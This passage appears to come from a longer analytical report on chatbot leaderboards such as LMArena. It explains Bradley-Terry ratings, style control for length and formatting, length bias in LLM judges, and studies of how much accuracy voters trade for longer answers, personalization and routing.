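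P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds of A winning are therefore s_A / s_B, and the logarithm of the odds is ln s_A − ln s_B. With β written for ln s, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The difference β_A − β_B is in logits, so a difference of 0 means a 50% win rate. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is ln 1.5, or 0.405. If B beats C at the same rate, the model predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A against C, a win rate of 69%, even if users have never compared A and C directly.

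With hundreds of models, no set of strengths fits every pair exactly, so a logistic regression finds the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost.

Published scores use the scale of chess ratings, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One logit is then about 174 points, and a gap converts to a win rate as follows:

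P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Only gaps matter, since adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction.

Detecting small gaps between models takes a lot of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles, n votes give a standard error of roughly 2/√n logits. With 1,000 votes, that is 0.063 logits, or 11 points, so the 95% margin is about 21 points either way. This estimate agrees with published margins. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), for example, a Google model with 1,111 votes has a margin of 21 points.

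### Adding length and formatting to the regression

Bradley-Terry strengths include everything that wins votes, including length and layout. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, separated these in August 2024 by adding four features to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* calls the method style control. The features compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature starts from the relative difference

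z = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

where L_A and L_B are the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a difference of 0.02 in size, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS treated the other three features in the same way and then normalized all four to make their effects comparable.

The new regression is

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

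where each γ is the effect of one style feature. The computer estimates the strengths and the style effects together. It can tell them apart because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. If one model's answers were always exactly three times as long as its only opponent's, the votes between them could not show whether voters liked the model or the length.

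An invented example shows the effect, using only the length feature and omitting the normalizing step. Model T is usually terse and model W is usually wordy. Users compare their answers 1,000 times, with no ties.

| Lengths | Votes | T wins | T's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T 100 words, W 300 words (z = −0.5) | 800 | 360 | 45% | −0.20 |
| T 300 words, W 100 words (z = +0.5) | 200 | 130 | 65% | +0.62 |
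| All battles | 1,000 | 490 | 49% | −0.04 |

Without control, T loses slightly more often than it wins and ranks 7 points below W. With control, the regression has two equations to satisfy, where d is the difference in strength between T and W:

d − 0.5γ = −0.20
d + 0.5γ = +0.62

Adding them gives d = 0.21, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.82. At equal length (z = 0), T would win 55% of the votes, so its rating is now 36 points above W's. The ranking changed, even though the answers are the same as before, because T gave the shorter answer in four out of five battles.

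### What LMSYS found, and what Arena does now

Length had by far the largest style effect in the 2024 data, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual after normalizing, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%.

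When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the effect of lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a count of lists partly measures length.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed across all prompts.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
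| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, had surprised many users by ranking level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With style control, it fell well behind. On a subset of harder prompts, style control moved it from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to joint 1st.

Formatting affected some models' rankings more than the small coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini down five places, while controlling for length alone moved it down two. The average effect across all votes can be small even when formatting makes a larger difference for a model that uses far more lists or bold text than its rivals.

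Style control is now routine. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, includes a version of Bradley-Terry with extra features for this purpose. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control. The controlled version is the default for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page on the ranking of October 28, 2026. For search, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from chat votes.

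### Tone and emoji

Style includes more than length and layout. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and tone to the regression. A language model sorted each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

Length still had the largest effect, at 0.238. A very positive tone had an effect of +0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, while the number of emoji made almost no difference. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned the Maverick version to win votes. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review (Willison, 2025).

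The tone results matter for directness because the researchers defined "neutral" as calm, factual and straightforward, which describes many short, direct answers. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones in 54%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so cheerful replies may win partly because they are longer. A developer who cuts both padding and warmth could lose votes for two reasons, and testing one change at a time would show which matters more.

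### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Arena's voters typically start a new conversation with two anonymous models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from the votes of people who are already using a chatbot. The company's chat application sometimes offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they have been using and one from another model, with neither model named. They can choose either answer, or mark both as good or both as bad. The conversation then continues from the winning answer.

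Few of these voters are enthusiasts. About 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons. But they are not typical of the public, since 88.6% have a college degree and their median age is 31.

Voters also favored longer answers. When two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, with ties making up most of the rest. That gap is roughly 1,500 words, or six minutes of reading, so the shorter answer may well have left something out. These extreme pairs provide little evidence of how users would choose between a 60-word answer and a 200-word one.

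Scale AI controls for length, formatting, loading time and whether a model was already part of the conversation. It measures length as the difference in tokens, so it treats 20 against 40 tokens the same as 500 against 520. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both often write long answers, and controlling for length alone moved Pro from 1st to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th.

Unexpectedly, answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, though it acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time therefore lowers the scores of slow models. Under this control alone, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th with extended reasoning and from 2nd to 4th without it.

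With all the controls in place, the version without extended reasoning scored 1,094 and the one with it scored 1,067. In direct battles, Claude models with reasoning did better on difficult prompts, but most prompts were easy. The control for loading time may also have removed part of the improvement from the score when the extra wait produced a better answer, so the lower score doesn't mean that reasoning made the answers worse.

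### Length bias in LLM judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often have an LLM judge compare answers instead. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has a model answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compares each answer with its own, and the model's win rate is its score.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could raise that score. They told each model either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

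| Prompt and scoring | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Concise, length-controlled | 41.9% | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Standard, length-controlled | 50.0% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| Detailed | 64.3% | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| Detailed, length-controlled | 51.6% | 30.3% | 22.0% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. The correction for length is a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so going from 200 to 400 extra words counts for less than the first 200. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates to estimate how each model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

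The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, but Claude 2.1's range only fell from 15 points to 12. Either the regression missed part of the length effect, or Claude's detailed answers contained more of the requested content.

Length control can also create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers short, so that the regression attributes their losses to length and adjusts the model's score upward. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length effect to prevent this.

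#### Why judges prefer longer answers

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a preference for length may partly be a preference for content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that decides which answer wins into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

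They tested the split by changing one part at a time, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers they padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. When they asked GPT-4 only to cover more or less, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

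GPT-4 therefore rewarded additional relevant material rather than length itself, apparently whether or not the user needed it. Prompting GPT-4 to give detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its own win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

Hu and colleagues measure the information in an answer by how unpredictable its text is, given the question. Odd wording would also raise that figure, so it is only a rough guide to useful content. They propose comparing answers with reference answers of similar length. This avoids estimating the effect of length, but it can't show whether a shorter answer would have been enough.

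#### Where judges and people differ

People also tend to vote for longer answers, so a judge's preference for length is a problem only to the extent that people don't share it. Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still included any preference voters had for length. The closer match after the correction therefore suggests that GPT-4, the judge, had given length more weight than people did, though the evidence for the improvement is moderate (p = 0.07).

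Hu and colleagues give one example of the same disagreement, from a task of deciding whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. When the answers were about equally long, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to test for such differences with a small set of human ratings. Their model treats the judge's score as

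judge's score = b × human score + γ × feature,

where the feature might be length. If γ is zero, the judge values length as much as people do, and if it is positive, the judge values length more. The method gives a confidence interval for γ and handles several features at once.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn against removing a preference that people and judges share. Suppose a given increase in length adds 0.25 logits to voters' preference for an answer and 0.30 to a judge's, a gap of 0.05. Setting the judge's length effect to zero would widen the gap to 0.25, and the judge would then choose shorter answers than voters want. An evaluator who wants to predict users' choices should correct the judge to match those users, but should ask it a different question to measure correctness alone.

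### When length carries content

All these corrections rely on observed choices. The answer lengths were not assigned at random, so anything that makes an answer both longer and better will be counted as part of the length effect. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation adds words and may also improve the answer. If it does, style control would lower a model's score for something voters were right to value.

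The invented battle between T and W has the same problem. T won 65% of the votes when it wrote the longer answer. Voters may have been impressed by the extra words, or those 200 questions may have needed an explanation that T gave and W left out. The votes would be the same in both cases, and the regression would put T 36 points ahead at equal length. In the second case, much of that lead would be false, because T's short answers lost on their merits.

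The size of the effect is also an average over all prompts and voters. Extra words may help explain a medical result but spoil an answer about a train time, and a single coefficient can't represent both. Arena's decision on search shows that the type of task matters, and users' tastes also differ.

A randomized trial would separate the effects of style and content better than a larger regression could. Researchers could take one correct answer, write a padded version with no new facts and another version with useful additions, and show voters random pairs. Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but GPT-4 chose between the answers instead of people. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials with people.

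Until such results exist, someone choosing a chatbot can compare the two rankings. The uncontrolled ranking better reflects which answers voters pick as written. The controlled ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to instruct the model to change the length of its answers, provided the shorter answers keep their content. If a model ranks much higher with control than without it, its presentation is probably losing it votes, and that may be easy to fix.

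### Reading the ranking of November 2026

The top models in the current text ranking are very close. The table shows the expected share of decisive votes for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, against each of several other models.

| Model | Score | Gap | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,527 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1,503 | 24 | 53.4% |
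| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,502 | 25 | 53.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

With a 24-point lead, about 53 out of 100 voters would choose the leader over the other model. A user who saw only a few answers from each would probably not notice a difference. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at about a hundredth of the top models' price, would win more than a third of the votes against the leader.

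Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's newest model in the table, while Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text ranking in February. They are one point apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%. Arena treats models as tied when their ranges of possible ranks overlap, and a one-point gap is far smaller than the margin of error for a newly added model. Fable 5.2 was not yet in the ranking Arena (2026) published four days earlier, on November 18.

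The default text ranking already adjusts for length, so the tie doesn't show that the newer model is better but loses votes because of the length of its answers. If Fable 5.2 lost votes by writing shorter answers than its rivals, the regression would have raised its score to compensate, and if it gained votes by writing longer ones, the regression would have lowered its score. Length could still explain part of the tie if its effect on these two models differed from the average, but the scores alone are no evidence of that.

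The choice of prompts offers another explanation. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. Suppose Fable 5.2 won 70% of battles against Opus 4.6 on those prompts and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate would be 51.1%, a lead of 8 rating points, which could easily fall within the margin of error. Voters may also miss errors that would lower a benchmark score, or dislike a tone or a dense style that a count of words and headers doesn't measure.

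Arena reports a median cost per task of $0.24 for Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and $0.07 for Opus 4.6. These votes give little reason to pay the difference for everyday chat. The overall score gives expert questions little weight, so a buyer who mostly asks them would learn more from the expert ranking or a test on those questions.

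## Estimating how much accuracy users would trade for style

Style control estimates which model would win if all answers had the same length and formatting. It doesn't account for whether the answers were right, so it can't show how much accuracy voters would give up for a longer or better formatted answer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) added an accuracy score for each answer to Arena's voting data. Their estimates put accuracy and length on one scale, which makes it possible to calculate how much of one voters would trade for the other.

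### Accuracy scores for 256,634 answers

The researchers combined two public sets of Arena votes, one from June to August 2024 and one from April to July 2025. After dropping battles in other languages and incomplete records, they had 128,317 English battles involving 105 models. Voters picked a winner in about two-thirds of these, called a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%.

The team recorded thirteen style features of each answer: length; counts of numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers and bold passages; whether it contained a table, emoji or links; a readability score; positive and negative tone; and assertive and tentative wording. None of these features measures directness, such as the number of words before the response addresses the question.

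An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, then scored each answer from 0 to 10 and was told to grade only factual accuracy, ignoring style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run, while a 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim. When one user asked when China holds its college entrance exam, the answer gave the right dates for 2023 and 2024 but added a false rule about the last weekend of June, and the judge gave it a 5. The average score was 7.5, and 40% of answers got a 10.

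The judge made mistakes too. When Claude Opus 4.8 regraded a sample of battles, it put 81% of answers in the same band (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10) as GLM 5.2, but it agreed on only 46% of the answers that GLM 5.2 had put in the middle band. When both judges saw a difference between the two answers in a battle, they agreed on the better one 84% of the time. Random grading errors usually make a factor look less important than it is, so voters may care about accuracy somewhat more than the estimates suggest.

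Across models, the average judged accuracy of ordinary answers had a correlation of 0.66 with the July 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combined seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. But differences between models explained only 9% of the variance in accuracy. The rest was between answers from the same model, which faced both easy and hard prompts. A benchmark score therefore predicts a model's average accuracy fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's next answer will be right.

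### The choice model

Fradkin and colleagues give each answer a utility, a number for how much a voter likes it. For user i, prompt p and model m, the predictable part is

V = β·x + γ·z + δ − a × L(s) + α × right.

The terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β·x | The thirteen style features of the answer, each multiplied by the user's taste for it |
| γ·z | Three traits of the model (its index score, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons first), each multiplied by the user's taste for it |
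| δ | Anything else that makes this model's answers more or less popular |
| L(s) | The utility an answer loses by having accuracy score s instead of 10 |
| a | How much this user cares about accuracy on this prompt, where 1 is average |
| α × right | A small bonus for the answer on the right of the screen |

If a voter doesn't reject both answers, the difference in V between them sets the win rate through the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, so V is in logits. What is new, apart from the accuracy term, is that tastes vary. The taste for a style feature is

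β = β₀ + B·h + ν,

where β₀ is the average taste and h is a set of three scores that summarize the prompt. B shows how tastes shift with those scores, and ν is the user's personal deviation from the average. The researchers assume that personal deviations follow a bell curve and estimate its width.

Most voters appear only once or a few times, so the variation in tastes has to be estimated from patterns across many battles. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), which fits a similar model to the same Arena data, gives an example. Suppose a large, slow model wins 60% of its battles against a small, fast one and 60% against another large, slow one. If everyone had the same tastes, making the first model slightly larger would raise both win rates equally. But people who chose the fast model probably care about speed, so the extra size will win over fewer of them. The difference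 between the two increases shows how much tastes vary.

Figures such as "9% of users prefer shorter answers" therefore come from the fitted bell curve, not from a count of people. As a check, Fradkin and colleagues generated artificial votes from known tastes, and the method accurately recovered the spread of tastes for length.

### What voters rewarded

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mostly because voters rejected very bad answers. With style and model held equal, an answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 about 73% of the time, while a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time.

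An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, all else being equal. Most other features have much smaller average effects. A table raises the win rate to 54%, and tentative wording lowers it to about 47.5%, so the average voter only mildly dislikes hedging.

Readability hardly affected the votes. The coefficient is 0.11 logits per standard deviation, but a few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation to 88 points, so moving from a hard text (15 points) to an easy one (76 points) would add about 0.08 logits, for a win rate of 52%. The readability formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so it would not capture most of what makes a dense phrase such as "snapshot-gated" hard to understand.

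When two answers have the same judged accuracy and style, a ten-point higher score on the benchmark index is associated with a gain of 0.12 logits, or a 53% win rate. This estimate leaves out much of what a better model offers. Without those controls, the gain is 0.25 logits, or a 56% win rate, so controlling for accuracy and style removes about half of the association. Neither estimate establishes that higher capability causes the gain, since developers of high-scoring models may also spend more on training them for conversation.

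### How many errors a longer answer can offset

Suppose a voter compares a perfect answer with one that is scored 7 but is one standard deviation longer. For the average voter, the longer answer loses 0.29 logits for its errors and gains 0.39 for its length. This puts it 0.10 logits ahead, so the perfect answer wins about 47.5% of the time.

The perfect answer wins about 62% of the time with someone whose taste for length is two standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation is 0.30, so this person's length coefficient is 0.39 − 0.60 = −0.21. The perfect answer therefore gains 0.29 for accuracy and 0.21 for being shorter.

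The table shows how often the perfect answer would beat rival answers with different accuracy scores, calculated from the published coefficients for a user with average concern for accuracy.

| Rival's accuracy score | Same length | Rival longer, average taste | Rival longer, taste two SDs below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 44% | 58% |
| 7 | 57% | 47.5% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% | 82% |

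For the average voter, the extra length makes up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to about 6, but it is far too little to make up for a seriously wrong answer.

The researchers measure length in logs, so its effect depends on the ratio between two lengths. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer, and a tenth had 1,700 or more. If the logs follow a bell curve, an increase of one standard deviation makes an answer about 3.3 times as long. Doubling the length then adds about 0.23 logits, which would raise a 50% win rate to about 56%.

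A length ratio of 3.3 can mean very different amounts of reading. Going from 60 words to 200 adds 35 seconds at average speed, while going from 400 to 1,300 adds almost four minutes. The choice model gives both increases the same value on the same prompt. It can't represent a user who likes 200 words better than 60 but finds 1,300 too many, so it can't identify an ideal length.

These estimates can also predict how Arena's voters would choose between the two invented models from the reading-time example, L (400 words, 94% right) and S (60 words, 90% right). L's answers are 6.7 times as long, which gives it an advantage of about 0.62 logits with the average voter. If a wrong answer typically scores 2, it loses 1.9 logits, so L's four fewer wrong answers per hundred add an average of 0.04 × 1.9 = 0.08 logits. L would win about two-thirds of the votes, and length would contribute roughly eight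 times as much to its lead as accuracy.

S came out ahead in the reading-time calculation whenever a right answer was worth less than 36 minutes of a user's time, but the average Arena voter would probably choose L even then. Among voters whose taste for length is two standard deviations below the mean, L would win about 44% of the votes.

### Differences between people and between prompts

The fitted curve implies that 9% of users prefer shorter answers on an average prompt. In a product with a million similar users, that would be 90,000 people, enough to produce a steady stream of complaints. This may partly explain why users complain about long answers even though the average vote favors them.

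Users also differ in how much weight they give to judged accuracy. The estimates imply that 16% give it none, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. At that higher weight, the perfect answer beats the longer one scored 7 in 52% of comparisons, compared with 40% at zero weight.

The 16% depends on assuming that nobody prefers errors. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fitted the data about as well. A model with three groups of users fitted slightly better than either. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. The last group would account for about 90% of the total weight on accuracy. Judge errors on answers that are hard to grade may also explain some of the apparent indifference.

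Users' preference for length also depends on the question, and one of the three prompt scores has an especially strong effect on it. The table shows how the preference changes with that score, using the published coefficients and holding the other two scores at their averages.

| Prompt's position on this score | Longer answer's win rate, average user | Users who prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
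| One SD above average | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 60% | 9% |
| One SD below average | 53% | 33% |
| Two SDs below average | 47% | 67% |

With all three scores combined, tastes for length vary as much between prompts as between people, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3 logits. If both follow bell curves, the shorter answer is the better match for about 18% of user-prompt pairs, twice the share of users it suits on an average prompt. A setting that fixes answer length for each user would miss the half of this variation that comes from prompts.

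The last row of the table extrapolates to unusual prompts. The scores are also statistical summaries with no plain meaning, so a product team can't use them to tell which questions need short answers. Caoui's results are easier to apply because they are sorted by topic. Extra length helped most in writing, casual conversation, information seeking and practical guidance, and less in mathematics and coding. However, Caoui found that the average user preferred longer answers on every topic, which is some reason to doubt the 47% in the last row.

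#### A second estimate from the same votes

Caoui's estimates use 85,257 battles, without an accuracy score for each answer. In that analysis, a ten-point lead on the index raises the log-odds of winning by 0.34, for a win rate of about 58%, compared with 53% in the later study. Much of the gap probably arises because Caoui's index is a proxy for both the correctness of the answers and the model's other strengths.

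The two studies also differ on length. In Caoui's study, the average user's taste for longer answers is 0.69 logits per standard deviation of length, with a spread of 1.10 between users. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 26% of users prefer shorter answers, almost three times the share in the later study. But Caoui measures length in tokens and Fradkin and colleagues use logs, so a standard deviation represents a different change in length in each study. The table compares how much the average user values the same increase in length.

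| Increase in length | Caoui | Fradkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 160 tokens | 0.05 logits | 0.23 logits |
| 800 to 2,000 tokens | 0.69 logits | 0.30 logits |

Caoui's scale gives most weight to differences between very long answers, where users may have stronger preferences either way. That could explain the larger share who prefer shorter answers. Somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of Arena's voters seem to prefer shorter answers, depending on the range of lengths they compare.

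Both studies found that users mostly agree on the value of a higher index score and disagree about style. In the later study, the spread in users' preferences was 0.99 logits for emoji and 0.02 for ten points of index score. About 46% of users dislike emoji, and 42% would prefer an answer without a table. Users could agree on the value of a model's general ability and still differ widely in how much they care about accuracy, since most errors vary from answer to answer within the same model.

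Caoui also estimated how much users gained from the new models released between July 2024 and July 2025. Higher capability accounted for about 60% of the gain, and changes in style, including length, for about 40%. Capability's share was largest for coding, at around 70%, and smallest for practical guidance, at 53% to 56%. These are predictions for a market in which users know what kind of answer to expect from each model.

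#### Whether the tastes last

A product can adapt to a user only if that user's tastes persist. Fradkin and colleagues treated every battle as if it came from a different person, because Arena mostly links votes cast in one sitting. An apparent difference between two people could therefore be the same person wanting a short answer at work and a long one in the evening, so the "9% of users" might be closer to 9% of occasions.

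*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) measured how much people differ in rewarding particular features of AI answers. Longer answers earned more on average. The estimated variance between people in how much they rewarded length was 5.9, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. This interval includes zero and is wide, so the result can neither confirm nor rule out lasting differences in people's taste for length.

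### Personal rankings of models

If tastes differ enough, the overall ranking could be wrong for many users. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking* with an older set of Arena votes. They selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, and ranked about 20 models separately for each. They then calculated the correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

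The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating that changes a little after each result. The researchers conclude from the lower figure that the overall ranking is misleading for most people.

Small samples are a more likely explanation for much of that figure. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, so each of 20 models would appear in about six of a typical user's battles. A model's score would have a standard error of about 0.8 logits, or 142 rating points, by the rule of thumb 2/√n. Even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their personal rankings would look very different. Dai (2026) warns more generally in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that people who act on rankings often ignore the noise in them.

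The gap between the two methods supports this explanation, because both used the same votes. A Bradley-Terry score can become extreme after a model wins its only two battles. Under Elo, every model starts with the same rating, which changes by at most 32 points per vote, so luck has a limited effect. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths personal tastes toward the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings came only from that user's votes, so a correlation of 0.43 is hard to explain unless users agree to some extent.

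The researchers also predicted each user's personal ranking from the topics and writing style of their prompts. These predictions had 12% less error than the average ranking under Bradley-Terry and 35% less under Elo. However, the improvement may not hold for new users, because the researchers trained the prediction model on 97 users with 778 features each and used the other 18 both to choose its design and to test it. A stronger test of personal taste would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves give similar rankings.

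### Choosing an answer for each user

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to predict how much users would gain from routing, which means choosing which model answers each request. For each of 4,916 Arena prompts, they collected one answer from each of ten models. They then simulated 1,000 users by drawing tastes from the fitted distributions. In the baseline, every user always got Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility.

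The table gives predicted win rates against that baseline. The samples of users and prompts differ slightly between rows.

| Method | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Give each user one fixed model that suits their tastes | 55% |
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Pick the best of ten Gemini 2.5 Pro answers for this user | 61% |
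| Pick a model before it answers, using the prompt and 40 past votes | 54% |
| Tell Gemini 2.5 Pro what this user likes | 68% |

Given both the prompt and the user's tastes, the router chose models with an average index of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users would still prefer the routed answers 65% of the time. No one model suited everyone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only 29% of the chosen answers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* likewise found, in data on paid use by developers and businesses, that no single model dominated across uses.

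This result supports choosing a lower-scoring model for some requests, but it doesn't mean users gave up accuracy. The router was given the accuracy score of every answer before choosing, so it could use a lower-scoring model on the prompts that model answered correctly. The result also doesn't show a preference for brevity, since most of the simulated users liked longer answers.

Much of the gain also came from having ten answers to choose from. Choosing among ten attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro improved utility about two-thirds as much as choosing among answers from ten different models. Generating ten answers to show one is slow and expensive, but when the system had to choose a model in advance, its predicted win rate fell to 54%, because the style and accuracy of an answer are hard to predict from the prompt.

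#### Telling one model what the user likes

Steering, which means adding instructions to the prompt, takes fewer resources. The researchers turned the strongest preferences of 100 simulated users into up to four plain instructions each, such as "Keep the answer short and to the point". Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with each user's instructions, and once more without any. The steered answers had a predicted win rate of 68% for the intended user, but only 49% for the average user. Using a single style for everyone would therefore have brought little benefit.

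Links account for 42% of the gain, but the choice model rewards a link whether or not it works, and some of the added links may be broken. If links had no value, the win rate would fall to 61%, slightly below the 64% for routing on the same prompts.

Steering also requires information about the user's tastes. When those tastes were learned from 40 simulated votes, the instructions produced 63% of the gain they produced when the tastes were already known. Few people would cast 40 votes to train a chatbot, but many could tell it in one sentence that they want short answers.

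These win rates are predictions from the fitted model, and no one voted on the routed or steered answers. The steering test is also partly circular, because if the equation indicates that a user likes short answers, the instruction asks for one and the same equation then gives it a higher score. The experiment shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions with little change in judged accuracy. Only new votes from people with known preferences could show whether those people like the answers.

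### What the votes leave out

The exchange rate between accuracy and length reflects how people vote, which can differ from what serves them, because voters can penalize only the errors they notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that in 50 checked conversations, 12 responses made factual claims and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, and in two cases the user picked the response with the most errors.

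Suppose, for example, that voters would take 0.58 logits off an answer for a certain kind of error but notice it only half the time. The penalty estimated from their votes would be roughly 0.29, which matches the estimate for an answer scored 7. If they had noticed every error, the perfect answer would have beaten the longer one about 55% of the time instead of narrowly losing. The true detection rate is unknown, so the estimated weight on accuracy is a poor guide to how much errors harm users.

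Votes are also quite noisy. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from AI search tools and agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may not be noise, because the users were judging answers to their own prompts and the experts were not.

As with style control, the length effect may partly reflect content. GLM 5.2 graded only accuracy, so an answer that covered one of three necessary steps could still get a 10 if that step was correct. A longer answer with all three steps would get the same score, and any extra votes it won would count toward the length coefficient. Caoui therefore treats that coefficient as a mix of preferences for verbosity and completeness. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, and people preferred complete, detailed answers.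 Cutting padding may therefore lose fewer votes than the 0.39 coefficient suggests, while cutting needed content could lose more.

The most important omission is probably the time it takes to read an answer. An Arena voter sees both answers before choosing, so picking the shorter one doesn't save any reading time. Many voters also skim, and they don't have to use the answer afterward. Someone who uses a chatbot for work picks the model first and then reads its answers, perhaps thirty times a day, so a more concise model would save them time. Arena voters and people who use chatbots for work could therefore have the same tastes and still make different choices.

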